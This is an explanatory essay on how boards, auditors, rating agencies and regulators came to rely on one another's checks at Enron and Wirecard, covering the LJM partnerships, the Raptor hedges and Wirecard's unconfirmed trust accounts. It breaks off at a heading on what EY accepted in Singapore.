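# When financial gatekeepers rely on each other: Enron, Wirecard and lessons for checking AI systems

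## How a listed company's accounts are checked, and what happened at Enron and Wirecard

A listed company is one whose shares the public can buy on a stock exchange. Most of its owners never see its contracts or bank statements, so they rely on its accounts, the periodic statements in which management reports what the company owns, owes and earns. Managers have reasons to make these figures look better than they are, because their pay and the company's ability to borrow can depend on them. Law and custom therefore place other parties between the managers and the investors: a board, an outside auditor, banks, rating agencies, stock analysts and public authorities.

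Enron, an energy trader in Houston, and Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, had all of these parties around them and still published false accounts for years. Enron collapsed in 2001 and Wirecard in 2020. In both cases, one party after another had accepted figures from somebody else. The pattern now also interests people who work on artificial intelligence, because developers, outside testers and governments have begun to divide the checking of AI systems in a similar way.

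### Who checks, and what each takes from others

Management prepares the accounts and vouches for them. The accounts depend on the company's internal controls, its routines for keeping the underlying records accurate. For example, one clerk enters an invoice and another releases the payment, someone compares the ledger with the bank statement every month, and an internal audit department checks for lapses in these routines. Every later checker relies on these records to some degree, and the executives responsible for the controls are often the people best placed to bypass them. In *What are the wider supervisory implications of the Wirecard case?*, a study for the European Parliament, Langenbucher, Leuz and colleagues (2020) recommend that the head of internal control report to the supervisory board, so that the board has a source of information independent of management.

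The board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest transactions and accepts the accounts before the company publishes them. American companies have a single board, which may include both executives and outsiders. A large German company has a management board that runs the business and a separate supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers, and nobody may sit on both. Members of the American board and the German supervisory board meet a limited number of times a year, and most of what they know comes from papers that management wrote. They mostly rely on the auditor for assurance that the figures are right.

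An external auditor is an outside accounting firm that examines a company's books. Unlike investors, it can ask for the contracts behind a sale and write to a bank or a customer to confirm a balance. It examines a sample of the records, and where its tests suggest that the internal controls work, it relies on them for much of the rest. It then gives an opinion on the accounts. A clean audit opinion states without reservations that they give a fair picture. The company pays for the audit. In Germany the shareholders' meeting chooses the auditor on a proposal from the supervisory board, which formally keeps the appointment out of management's hands, but Langenbucher and colleagues still count the payment among the reasons an auditor may want to please the client.

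Lenders base much of their decision about whether to risk their own money on the audited accounts, but they don't certify anything to the public. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and the safer grades are called "investment grade". It too works largely from the company's accounts and from talks with its management. American federal and state rules use credit ratings to limit which bonds money market funds, state pension funds and insurers may hold. Stock analysts, who mostly work for banks and brokers, read the same accounts and publish forecasts and recommendations to buy or sell.

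A securities regulator sits above these private parties. In the United States it is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and in Germany it is BaFin, which also supervises banks and insurers. A regulator sets disclosure rules, reviews some filings and investigates suspected breaches, but it does not vouch for a company's accounts. *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a report by the staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, describes an SEC with too few staff to root out corporate fraud directly. The whole system was based on the assumption that the SEC could depend on private parties as the "first and primary restraint". The committee's staff concluded that this assumption had proved badly wrong at Enron.

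The last party oversees the auditors. In the United States this is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron; before that the profession largely supervised itself. Germany has an Auditor Oversight Body inside a federal office for economic affairs. Its inspectors visit audit firms, the largest ones every year, and review how they work, but do not audit the clients again. The American board publishes its findings on each firm. At the time of Wirecard's collapse, the German body published only an annual report on its work as a whole, so an investor could know that inspectors had visited Wirecard's auditor, EY, without learning anything about the quality of EY's work. Langenbucher and colleagues could not establish whether the inspectors had opened the Wirecard file before October 2019.

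### Why checkers rely on each other

Reliance means taking another party's result as given instead of checking the matter oneself. The alternative is hard to defend, even though reliance gets a bad name after a scandal. Suppose a company borrows from forty banks. If each bank sent its own accountants to count the cash and read the contracts, the company would go through forty audits to establish the same facts, and the expense would raise its borrowing costs and its customers' prices. One good audit that all forty banks can read is far cheaper. Listed companies paid for audits long before any law required them, probably because investors who trust a company's figures ask for a lower return on their money.

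The same reasoning limits how much checking a society should want. Langenbucher and colleagues say that regulation cannot aim to prevent all fraud, because that would cost honest businesses too much and choke off the raising of capital. But they also point out that a large fraud makes investors suspicious of honest companies, which then pay more for capital, and that a company that chooses a weak auditor bears only part of this damage. Left alone, companies will probably buy less checking than the market as a whole needs.

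However, reliance works only if somebody has made a first-hand check of the fact that the others care about. A first-hand check uses evidence that comes directly from the source, without passing through the party under examination. Forty banks can safely rely on one audit if the auditor has checked first-hand where the cash is. Reliance can fail when the auditor trusts the board to have looked into a matter and the board trusts the auditor to have done so. This is called mutual reliance. Two or more checkers each treat another as the one who verifies, so nobody may do so, even though the company looks very well supervised from outside.

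### Gatekeepers and the promise of "reasonable assurance"

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out the theory behind this arrangement in his 1986 article *Gatekeepers*. Governments mostly try to deter fraud by punishing the fraudster, but Kraakman studied laws that place a duty on a third party who can stop the fraud by refusing to cooperate. A listed company must file audited accounts, so an auditor without any police powers can stop a fraud by refusing to sign them. Kraakman argued that this approach works only if the third party can detect misconduct at a reasonable cost and the wrongdoer cannot hire someone more obliging.

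A gatekeeper is a party outside management whose approval a company needs and whose job includes stopping misconduct. Auditors fit this description best. Rating agencies fit it when a company cannot borrow on workable terms without a rating. Analysts fit it only loosely, since a company can operate without a "buy" recommendation. The Senate staff nevertheless counted them among Enron's watchdogs.

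John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, argued that gatekeepers have reason to refuse some paying clients to protect their own reputations, most fully in the book *Gatekeepers* (2006). An auditor with hundreds of clients lends each of them a reputation that took decades to earn. The fee from any one client is small compared with the value of that reputation, so a rational auditor should not risk it for a single fraudster. Coffee wrote with Enron in mind, where the argument had plainly failed. He put much of the blame on the 1990s, when the threat of lawsuits against auditors receded while their income from consulting for the same clients grew.

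There are other reasons to doubt that reputation is enough to keep auditors careful. Outsiders cannot watch an audit, and few could judge one if they did, so they can hardly tell a careful firm from a careless one until a client collapses. It has also become hard to believe that the market would let a careless firm fail. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002. Four large firms remain, they audit nearly all big listed companies, and Langenbucher and colleagues point out that each has since had major accounting failures among its clients and survived.

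An auditor also promises less than most people suppose. The international auditing standard on fraud, ISA 240, requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts as a whole are free of material misstatement, whether caused by fraud or error. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, but not certainty. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to affect the decisions of someone who reads the accounts. ISA 240 states that fraud is harder to find than error, because a fraudster may hide it by forging documents or lying to the auditor. It also places the main responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud on management and those who oversee management.

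This seems a fair account of what sampling can achieve, but it leaves an awkward division of labour between auditors and directors. Directors rely on the auditor for reassurance about the figures, while under the auditor's own standard, questions of fraud go back to the directors. After Wirecard collapsed, EY's chief executive, Carmine Di Sibio, wrote to clients and pointed to the responsibilities of the supervisory board.

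Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the law requires of an audit and what the public believes it delivers. Langenbucher and colleagues accept that some of this gap is hindsight, since every fraud looks obvious once it is over. But they think auditors have also drifted towards asking whether the accounts comply with the accounting rules, and away from asking whether the picture is true. They mention an older example from the United States, where auditors once testified to a company's financial position. Around the time that courts widened auditors' responsibilities in the 1920s, auditors moved to certifying compliance with accounting standards. One reading of the change is that the profession wanted to lower expectations and reduce its own liability.

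Although an audit gives only reasonable assurance, an auditor who finds signs of fraud must investigate them and, if the matter is material, change the audit opinion. A red flag is a fact that should make a checker stop relying on others and investigate. There were red flags at both Enron and Wirecard well before they collapsed.

### Enron

Enron began as a pipeline company and became one of the largest traders of gas and electricity in the United States. It needed a good credit rating, because others would not sign long contracts with a trader that might default, and heavy debt on its balance sheet would have endangered that rating.

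Enron made wide use of special purpose entities, which are separate companies or partnerships set up for one narrow task, such as owning a power plant and borrowing against it. Such entities are common and legal. Under the American accounting rules of the time, a sponsoring company could leave an entity's debts out of its own accounts if a truly independent investor controlled the entity and had put in equity, truly at risk, of at least 3 per cent of the entity's assets. Some of Enron's entities did not meet these conditions. The board also allowed Andrew Fastow, the finance chief, to run partnerships that traded with Enron.

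In October 2001 Enron announced a large quarterly loss and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. On 8 November it restated its accounts for the previous four and a half years to include entities it had wrongly left out. For 2000, the correction reduced profit by $99 million and added $628 million of debt, according to the investigation that William Powers led for Enron's board. On 2 December Enron filed for bankruptcy, then the largest in US history.

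Stock analysts and rating agencies reacted late to Enron's misconduct. When news of it first broke, all 15 analysts at major Wall Street firms who covered Enron recommended its shares. Three weeks later, after Enron had restated its accounts, ten still did. The analysts' employers wanted Enron's investment banking business, and staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs considered this the main reason for the recommendations. Rating agencies had no such conflict, but they still rated Enron investment grade until four days before its bankruptcy. The staff attributed this to the agencies' lack of diligence and failure to ask probing questions.

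The SEC's role is perhaps the most instructive, because the agency kept relying on the private gatekeepers after it had reason to trust them less. Its chairman, Arthur Levitt, said in a 1998 speech that managers, auditors and analysts were joining in "a game of nods and winks" over company earnings. Restatements, in which a company admits that accounts it had already published were wrong, rose from three in 1981 to 270 in 2001. Yet SEC staff reviewed none of Enron's financial filings for the years after 1997, when the business was growing fast and changing in nature. The agency had also allowed Enron certain accounting practices and exempted it from certain rules, but had no procedure for checking later whether Enron kept to the terms.

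American courts dealt with the main Enron criminal cases years ago. Fastow pleaded guilty in 2004. In 2006 a jury convicted Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, both former chief executives. Lay died before sentencing, and a judge vacated his conviction.

### Wirecard

Wirecard started in 1999, joined the stock market in 2005 and in 2018 entered the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. It handled payments between shops, banks and card companies. A firm that accepts card payments on a merchant's behalf, called an acquirer, needs licences. Where Wirecard had none, it claimed to use third-party acquiring, in which it passed merchants on to partner firms that processed the payments and owed it a share of the income. Most of this reported business ran through three partners, Senjo in Singapore, Al Alam in Dubai and Payeasy in the Philippines, as the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Urteil im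 Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* of 12 November 2026 recounts.

The proceeds were supposedly in trust accounts in Asia. A trustee holds such an account in its own name for someone else's benefit, so the bank's customer is the trustee. A company that says it owns the money can show this only with the trustee's papers or by getting the bank to confirm the arrangement. EY, which gave Wirecard clean opinions for every year from 2009 to 2018, reportedly accepted confirmations in the name of a trustee.

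The *Financial Times* began writing about inconsistencies in Wirecard's accounts in 2015. In 2016 an analysts' report under the name Zatarra accused the company of fraud and money laundering. After a detailed *Financial Times* article in January 2019, BaFin asked a private accounting panel with a public mandate to examine the accounts. BaFin also banned new bets against the shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against the *Financial Times* journalist and several short sellers (investors who profit when a price falls). Langenbucher and colleagues suggest that some investors may have read the ban as a sign that BaFin knew the critics were wrong, and so relied on a check that nobody had made.

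In October 2019 Wirecard hired another audit firm, KPMG, for a special investigation. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify €1 billion in foreign bank accounts. EY then withheld its opinion on the 2019 accounts, and in June the company admitted that €1.9 billion was missing and filed for insolvency. Reports from the later trial put the sum at €1.7 billion. Michael Jaffé, the insolvency administrator, has found no trace of the money.

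### The Munich trial

Three former Wirecard managers have been on trial in Munich since 8 December 2022: the chief executive, Markus Braun; the head of the Dubai business, Oliver Bellenhaus; and the chief accountant. Prosecutors accuse them of inventing revenue over many years to deceive the banks that lent to the company, and estimate the damage at €3 billion. A fourth central figure, the former sales chief Jan Marsalek, disappeared in 2020.

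Nobody now disputes that there was fraud at Wirecard, but the defendants disagree about who took part. The judges have shown them sham contracts and forged account balances. Bellenhaus, who has confirmed the main points of the indictment, told the court that the company's figures were "synthetic fictions". Braun, the former chief executive, denies any involvement. He maintains that the partner business was real and that Marsalek, Bellenhaus and others diverted its profits without his knowledge. He also argues that he would not have kept nearly all his fortune in Wirecard shares if he had known of the fraud. The former chief accountant also denies complicity.

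In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, called Braun's account "speculation". Extensive inquiries had turned up no sign that the partner business existed or that anyone had embezzled profits from it, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. The judges also gave formal notice that they may confiscate almost €39 million from Braun if they convict him. These are interim statements, not findings of guilt. As of mid-November no document had surfaced that proves Braun's participation beyond doubt, and the chat messages were already missing from the phone he handed to prosecutors in 2020.

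Braun has been in custody since July 2020 and has not been convicted. The prosecutors are due to give their closing speech on 10 December 2026. German law allows a defendant the last word, and Braun wants a full day for his. The court plans to announce its verdict on 14 January 2027, though that date could be postponed again, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard* of 3 December.

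## Approving deals with an insider: Enron's board and its auditor

Enron's board allowed Andrew Fastow to run two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2. It approved the first in June 1999 and the second, which was larger, that October. By the summer of 2001 the two had made more than 20 deals with Enron. Fastow had an interest on both sides of every deal because he was Enron's finance chief and also managed the partnerships. He knew which assets Enron wanted to sell, how badly and how soon, and he made more money when it sold them cheaply.

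Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting from a business that dealt with the company, unless the chief executive found that the arrangement would not harm Enron. Kenneth Lay made that finding and the board ratified it. Management argued for LJM2 on the grounds that Fastow knew the assets and could buy them faster and at less cost than an outsider. By accepting this argument, the directors took on the job of making sure that Enron got terms as good as an outsider would have offered. That required comparing each price with what an outside buyer would have paid, and few people at Enron, if any, seem to have done this regularly.

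Two inquiries reconstructed what happened. William Powers, Raymond Troubh and Herbert Winokur wrote *Report of Investigation* (2002) for Enron's own board. They could not compel anyone to talk, Fastow declined to answer most of their questions, and the auditor, Arthur Andersen, did not let them interview its staff. Winokur had also chaired the board's Finance Committee while the deals went on, so Powers and Troubh alone wrote the passages that judge the board. For *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed documents and interviewed 13 directors at length.

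### The controls on paper

The board set up hardly any controls for LJM1, because the directors believed they were approving a single deal with fixed terms. They approved it in a one-hour telephone meeting that also dealt with a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. The controls came with LJM2 and multiplied over the next 16 months. Baird and Picker (2002), in *Enron*, a reader for a law course, reprint the pages on which Powers and Troubh list them. A deal was supposed to meet them in roughly this order:

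1. Enron employees who did not report to Fastow negotiated for Enron.
2. They filled in Enron's usual deal approval sheet and a special LJM sheet, both with signature lines. A checklist asked about other possible buyers and whether the two sides had bargained at arm's length, as strangers would.
3. Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer, and Richard Buy, the chief risk officer, reviewed and approved the deal.
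4. Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president, approved it as well. The board heard of this control in October 2000.
5. Andersen advised on the accounting, and the law firm Vinson & Elkins advised on what Enron had to disclose.
6. The board's Audit Committee went over the past year's deals every February. From October 2000 the Finance Committee was to do the same every quarter.
7. Skilling, and later the Compensation Committee, looked at what Fastow earned from the partnerships.

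The two inquiries disagree about the early version of the controls. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found only Causey's name in the October 1999 presentation on LJM2, while Powers and Troubh also list Buy and the yearly review. Powers and Troubh accept that the controls were a genuine effort, but think that a conflict of interest that needed so many of them should never have been allowed. A simpler fault is that the controls never specified which of these people would determine whether a price was fair.

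### What the signers examined

Enron's negotiators had the best chance to get it a better price, but Powers and colleagues found that in at least 13 deals they reported to Fastow, directly or indirectly. One of them, Ben Glisan, also had a private stake in staying on good terms with him. Enron's papers list Glisan as its negotiator for three of the large hedging deals of 2000. That spring he had put $5,800 into a side partnership with Fastow, and within a month or two he got about $1 million back.

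Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, objected to some of the deals with LJM2. When LJM2 apparently asked for at least $1 million to hold some securities briefly, Enron's staff offered $100,000. Fastow called one of them to complain. McMahon says he then confronted Fastow, and LJM2 accepted the $100,000. On another deal, in which Enron bought back a gas business from LJM2, McMahon at first refused to sign and wrote under the signature line, "There were no economics run to demonstrate this investment makes sense." In March 2000 he went to Skilling. His notes for the meeting describe pressure to accept deals he thought were bad for Enron, but Skilling remembers a talk about McMahon's pay. McMahon soon moved to another post in the company, and neither man took the matter to Lay or the board.

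The approval sheets should have shown at a glance whether the process was working. Some deals had no sheet, some sheets lacked required signatures, and some deals closed before the paperwork was finished. The first of the hedging vehicles known as Raptors took effect on 18 April 2000, but Glisan, Causey and Buy signed its LJM sheet some time between 22 May and 12 June, and Skilling did not sign it. Investigators found no sheet for the third Raptor. Skilling, Causey and Buy all signed the sheet for the fourth, but only about six months after the closing, too late to stop the deal.

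Causey and Buy did review deals, but by their own account they considered only procedure and risk, and neither asked whether a deal as a whole was fair to Enron. They also didn't set up a way to find every LJM deal. In several cases Enron sold an asset to one of the partnerships shortly before the end of a quarter, booked the benefit and later bought the asset back. Some of the buybacks never reached either man. One of the assets sold and bought back was a 13 per cent stake in a company building a power plant at Cuiabá in Brazil. LJM1 paid $11.3 million for it in September 1999, and the sale let Enron record $65 million of income on a related gas contract. The project then ran into serious technical and environmental trouble, but Enron bought the stake back for $14.4 million in August 2001.

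Causey and Buy did not explain themselves publicly at the hearing called for that purpose. *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002), from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, records the chairman's announcement on 7 February 2002 that both men would invoke their right not to incriminate themselves. Committee staff had interviewed them in private. The sources do not show who either man thought was checking the price.

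Skilling testified that he "was not required to approve those transactions." The directors had thought otherwise since October 2000, when Fastow told the Finance Committee that Skilling, Causey and Buy approved every deal. The minutes list Skilling as present at that meeting, but he said he did not recall hearing the remark. Jordan Mintz, an Enron lawyer, tried several times to get Skilling's signature on LJM sheets and failed; Skilling testified that the papers never reached him. In March 2001, five months after the Finance Committee meeting, Mintz wrote to Causey and Buy asking that Skilling regularly sign off on the deals. He also wanted Enron to look harder for other buyers before it turned to LJM, and to test more rigorously whether the deals were fair.

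### What the lawyers and the committees saw

Directors relied on Vinson & Elkins to catch problems that the firm had not checked for. LJM2 raised money from outside investors with a long sales document, which listed two of Fastow's subordinates, Glisan and Michael Kopper, among LJM2's managers. Neither had the permission that the code of conduct required for this role. The document also advertised the managers' access to inside information about Enron. Winokur later testified that the Finance Committee knew the law firm had reviewed the document and counted on the firm to report any problem. But the firm's lawyers, and Enron's own, had concentrated on making sure that the offer did not appear to come from Enron. One director, Robert Belfer, received a copy as a possible investor and threw it away unread.

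The firm also helped draft Enron's public statements about the partnerships, in which Enron claimed that the terms were reasonable compared with deals between unrelated parties. Powers and colleagues found no apparent factual basis for this claim. Checking the prices was not a law firm's job, but an investor who read the statements would probably have assumed that somebody had done it.

In February 2000 the Audit Committee made its first yearly review from a single sheet, which listed eight deals, each with an approximate value and a description of ten words or fewer, and left out two others. The review with Causey took 15 to 30 minutes according to the Senate subcommittee, or 10 to 15 according to Powers and colleagues. A year later the committee had a two-page list of twelve deals, which left out the buybacks. Causey presented the deals as made at arm's length and the process as working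 well. No member ever asked for an approval sheet, though most ran to only a few pages and the full set would have shown the blank lines.

The Finance Committee carried out its quarterly review once. No list of deals arrived for its May 2001 meeting, and Winokur assumed there had been none. In August he heard that Fastow had sold his interest in LJM2, and thought this ended the conflict of interest. No director asked who the buyer was. It was Kopper, who had worked for Fastow until that July.

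The review of Fastow's earnings failed in a similar way. Many directors assumed that Skilling, as Fastow's superior, was monitoring them. Skilling had seen only a handwritten note from Fastow, which he used to satisfy himself that Fastow had more at stake in Enron than in the partnerships. In October 2000 the Finance Committee asked the Compensation Committee to look into Fastow's earnings. The Compensation Committee's chairman, Charles LeMaistre, asked Enron's pay officer for the outside income of all senior executives, without naming Fastow, because he wanted to avoid gossip. When she did not supply the figures, he asked once more and then dropped the request.

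A year later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported on Fastow's profits, LeMaistre and another director telephoned him to ask about them. Fastow put his total at $45 million, and LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes. The board sent Fastow on leave the next day. The figure came from Fastow himself, so this was still not a first-hand check. Powers and Troubh note that the board could have required his tax returns from the partnerships. It could also have asked for the report that LJM2 gave its investors in October 2000. Fastow had told the Finance Committee that May to expect a return of about 18 per cent a year. The investors' papers projected 51 per cent according to Powers and colleagues, while the Senate subcommittee quotes 69 per cent from the same investors' meeting.

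### One Raptor in numbers

The hedging deals did Enron the most damage, and a simple version of one shows how easy the flaw would have been to find. Enron owned stakes in young companies and had to report changes in their value as profit or loss every quarter. The stakes had risen sharply, and Skilling wanted to protect the gains. A company can do this with a hedge, a contract in which it pays someone else to take on the loss if an investment falls. Many of Enron's stakes were too large and too hard to sell for an ordinary hedge with an outsider, so Enron created its own counterparties, the four Raptors. The first operated through a company called Talon, which started out roughly as follows.

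| Talon's position at the start | Amount | Provided by |
|---|---|---|
| Enron shares and rights to Enron shares, at market value | $537 million | Enron |
| A written promise to pay | $50 million | Enron |
| Cash | $30 million | LJM2 |
| Total assets | $617 million | |
| Talon's debt to Enron | $400 million | |
| Left over to cover losses | $217 million | |

Talon had agreed not to sell or hedge the shares for three years, so Enron valued them at about 35 per cent below the market price. This discount was worth $187 million, which together with LJM2's $30 million makes up the $217 million in the last line.

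Suppose the hedged investments lose $150 million. Talon owes Enron that sum, and Enron records it as a gain, which offsets the loss in its reported profit. But apart from $30 million in cash, Talon can pay only with Enron's own shares and Enron's own promise. If Enron's share price has fallen by 30 per cent, the shares are worth $376 million and Talon's assets total $456 million. After subtracting its $400 million debt, Talon has $56 million left to pay the $150 million it owes Enron. A fall of about one-eighth in Enron's share price would be enough to leave Talon unable to pay in full.

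The cash was no real protection either. Under an unwritten understanding, Talon would not hedge anything until LJM2 had received $41 million or a 30 per cent annual return, whichever was greater. To supply the money, Enron paid Talon $41 million for the right to sell Talon 7.2 million Enron shares at $57.50 each, when they traded at $68. Enron was in effect betting against its own shares, for no evident business reason. Talon then paid $41 million to LJM2, which had recovered its $30 million and made a profit of $11 million in less than four months. For accounting purposes, Enron still treated the $30 million as an outsider's money at risk, which it needed to keep Talon off its books. Fastow later told LJM2's investors that the partnership had already received its "return of and on capital".

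A director needed no accounting skill to ask who would pay if the investments fell, and with what. The Finance Committee came close to the answer on 1 May 2000, when Enron's corporate secretary noted on the presentation that the structure "does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility" (P&L is profit and loss). This meant the structure was not a real hedge, because a hedge transfers risk. The presentation also listed "accounting scrutiny" as the plan's first risk, and its remedy was that Causey and Andersen had reviewed the plan. The committee recommended the deal and the board approved it the next day. The directors say that nobody told them about the $41 million, which was in the internal deal summary that no member of the Finance Committee recalled seeing or requesting.

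The valuation opinions gave less assurance than they seemed to. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had supported the 35 per cent discount, largely because Talon could not sell or hedge the shares. In October 2000 Enron protected Talon against a fall in the same shares, and Causey signed a waiver of the restriction. The discount stayed, although much of the reason for it had gone. When Enron propped up the Raptors in March 2001, its own research group calculated a new discount without knowing that Enron would protect those shares too. The group's head learned of the protection months later and told Andersen that it could not be reconciled with the discount.

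By then the investments and Enron's shares were falling together, which was the weakness in the example. In the first quarter of 2001 the Raptors were $504 million short. Enron put in another $800 million or so of rights to its own shares and reported a loss of only $36.6 million. It ended the Raptors in September and took a charge of $710 million before tax. Leaving that charge aside, Enron had reported pre-tax earnings of $1.5 billion over the five quarters in which it used the Raptors. Powers and colleagues calculate that without them the figure would have been $429 million.

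### Andersen's doubts and its fees

Andersen's partners saw the conflict of interest before the board did. On 28 May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, of the firm's professional standards group, wrote to David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit. He thought a venture run by Enron's finance chief was a terrible idea, with "conflicts galore", and wondered why any director in his right mind would approve it. Duncan replied that he "really couldn't agree more". He added that Andersen would go along only if the chief executive, the general counsel and the board approved.

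The board then approved LJM1, and when LJM2 came up in October, the Finance Committee's minutes listed Andersen's review as one of the reasons for comfort. Several directors said later that they had expected Andersen to review the deals as a safeguard. Andersen had made the board's consent its condition, so each was relying on the other, but the board did not know what Andersen's own partners thought of the plan.

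Andersen internally rated Enron a "maximum" risk client for 1999 and 2000. On 5 February 2001, 14 senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They talked at length about Fastow's two roles and what he earned, and decided to keep it. According to later disclosures, they also meant to suggest that a special board committee look at whether the LJM deals were fair. A week later, Duncan told the Audit Committee that Andersen had found no material weaknesses and would give a clean opinion on Enron's internal controls. Powers and colleagues heard that the committee also met the auditors without management present and asked whether anything worried them, but nothing suggests that the auditors brought up LJM.

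Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Some of that other work was advising on structures that its auditors then had to judge. The firm billed about $1.3 million for work on the Raptors alone. It also did much of Enron's internal auditing, so in these areas it was checking its own work. Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor who chaired the Audit Committee, saw Andersen's early involvement in the deals as an advantage. At the Senate hearing, Senator Susan Collins asked him whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management. He replied that they "would not last very long if they did that".

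None of this proves that Andersen kept quiet because of the fees. The partners may have persuaded themselves that the accounting was defensible, and in September 2001 the firm made Enron reverse an entry that had overstated shareholders' equity by $1 billion. But reliance cannot explain why Duncan told colleagues about his doubts but not the committee. In March 2001 Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from his oversight role at Enron because Enron asked it to, and the directors say they never heard about that either.

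### Sherron Watkins's warning

The day after Skilling resigned in August 2001, Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, wrote to Lay that she was "incredibly nervous" that the company would collapse in accounting scandals. She wrote that the Raptors' outside owners had nothing to lose, and that the value in the vehicles came from Enron's own stock and from contracts that were losing money. She expected the reply that many clever people and many accountants, including Andersen's, had "blessed the accounting treatment", but she thought this would not protect Enron once the public understood the deals.

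Enron gave the inquiry to Vinson & Elkins, which had prepared documents for many of the same transactions. The firm agreed with Enron's general counsel at the outset not to second-guess Andersen's accounting or analyse every deal. This limit excluded Watkins's main complaint, that the accounting was wrong even though Andersen had approved it. The lawyers reported in October that they had found nothing to justify a wider investigation.

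The directors learned of the letter at their meeting on 8 October, where they heard that it came from an anonymous employee and concerned LJM and related parties. By their account, nobody mentioned the Raptors, and they did not see the letter or the lawyers' report until Enron was collapsing. None of them asked who had written the letter. At the same meeting, management announced that it was closing the Raptors at a cost of about $800 million. Most of the directors later told Senate staff that they had left the meeting thinking the company was on track. Watkins had also called an Andersen partner outside the Enron team, who passed her concerns on to Duncan in writing in August.

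### Reliance, conflict of interest or consent

All 13 directors interviewed by the Senate staff denied that they had failed in their duty. They said they had relied on management, Andersen and Vinson & Elkins, and could not have fixed problems that others hid from them. Winokur called a directorship a "part-time job" by nature. This defence has considerable merit. Management gave the committees incomplete lists, never brought the third Raptor to them, and did not tell them about the $504 million hole or the rescue in March 2001. Powers and Troubh judged the board harshly, but they did not blame it for failing to act on what it never learned.

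The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations went further and found that the board had "knowingly allowed" high-risk accounting. Its evidence begins with an Audit Committee meeting in London in February 1999, where Andersen gave the members a one-page summary in which every accounting issue had at least one high-risk rating. Duncan's private copy has a handwritten note that many of Enron's practices "push limits" and that others might see them differently. A lawyer for Thomas Bauer, another Andersen partner at the meeting, confirmed that the auditors told the committee this, but Jaedicke did not remember it. Bauer's side had an interest in showing that the board knew, so the remark is weaker evidence than the summary, which the members certainly received. Similar briefings followed once or twice a year until 2001.

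High-risk accounting is not necessarily false, though. Andersen recommended no change at the London meeting and gave Enron a clean opinion every year. Jaedicke recalled that when the committee asked how the auditors felt, the usual answer was "one of comfort". An audit committee is entitled to give weight to that answer, but not to rely on it alone when the auditor has just marked the company's main accounting practices as high risk. Charles Elson, a governance expert who testified to the Senate, called such a warning "a giant red flag" and thought it might have justified bringing in another party to evaluate the accounting.

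The directors consented to the conflict of interest. They knew that Fastow would be on both sides of the deals, and they approved this three times, the last time for a partnership that was never formed. They also had good reason to know that the Raptors existed to keep losses out of the profit figures. The evidence does not show that they knew the accounts were wrong or knew that Fastow was making tens of millions of dollars. On those matters they carelessly relied on others. Some directors may also have had reasons not to press for answers. Enron paid two of them consulting fees on top of their board pay, $493,914 in one case in 2000, and gave money to institutions that employed other directors. These payments are grounds for suspicion, but nobody has linked a particular vote to a particular payment.

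The right remedy depends on whether the directors already knew the facts. Another report from management would have done little about the conflict or the purpose of the Raptors, because the directors already had the main facts and approved the plans anyway. But on the prices and Fastow's profits, a director who spent an afternoon reading LJM2's report to its investors and a few approval sheets would have learned more than the committees did in two years.

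## Confirming that the money exists: the audit of Wirecard

Enron's directors had to judge complicated deals, whereas the decisive question at Wirecard was whether certain banks held the money that the company reported. Auditors routinely check this through external confirmation, in which they obtain a reply about a balance or contract directly from a bank or other third party. EY audited Wirecard for a decade, but for the trust accounts in Singapore it accepted the trustee's word rather than confirming the balances directly with a bank.

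### The steps of a bank confirmation

The international standard on confirmations, ISA 505, requires auditors to keep control of the exchange from start to finish. For an ordinary bank account this means roughly the following:

1. The auditors choose whom to ask. They take the address of the bank's confirmations office from the bank itself or a public register, because a fraudster who supplies the contact details can also supply the person who answers.
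2. They send the request themselves. The client signs a permission for the bank to reply, but does not handle the letter. The request asks for the balance on the closing date, the name of the account holder and any restriction on the money.
3. The bank replies straight to the auditors. A reply that the client forwards has passed through the hands of the party under examination.
4. The auditors test whether the reply is genuine. They can call the bank on a number they found independently, check that the signatory works there and compare the balance with later statements. If they have serious doubts, they can ask the company to move some of the money to a bank they know.

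An auditor who doubts a reply must look for further evidence. If management will not let the auditor write to a bank, the auditor must ask why, consider whether the refusal points to fraud and try to verify the balance another way. If that fails, the auditor must tell the board and consider changing the audit opinion. ISA 505 largely leaves auditors to decide, based on their judgement of the risk, whether to request bank confirmations at all.

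Under ISA 240, the fraud standard, auditors may accept a document as genuine unless they have reason to doubt it. But they must assume in every audit that managers could override the controls, however honest those managers have seemed in the past.

EY's audits of Wirecard formally followed the standards of the German institute of auditors, which are much the same on these points. They rank a third party's confirmation above a company's internal memo and allow an auditor to presume that documents are authentic only while nothing suggests otherwise.

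### When a trustee holds the account

Confirming a balance is harder when a trustee holds the account. The bank's customer is then the trustee, so the bank needs the trustee's permission to answer an auditor and may have no record of the company that claims the money. The auditor must also establish both that the account holds the money and that the money belongs to the client. The bank can confirm the balance but may not know whose money it is. A letter from the trustee naming the owner does not prove that the account holds anything. A dishonest trustee could even show one real balance to several clients.

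A careful auditor would read the trust agreement, have the trustee instruct the bank to reply, and then write to the bank as in any other audit. The auditor would also check who owns the trustee, whose money it holds and whether it has ties to the client. Under ISA 505, a trustee's letter can count as an external confirmation because the trustee is a third party. But the client usually chooses the trustee and pays its fees, so the letter's reliability depends on the trustee's independence.

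### What EY accepted in Singapore

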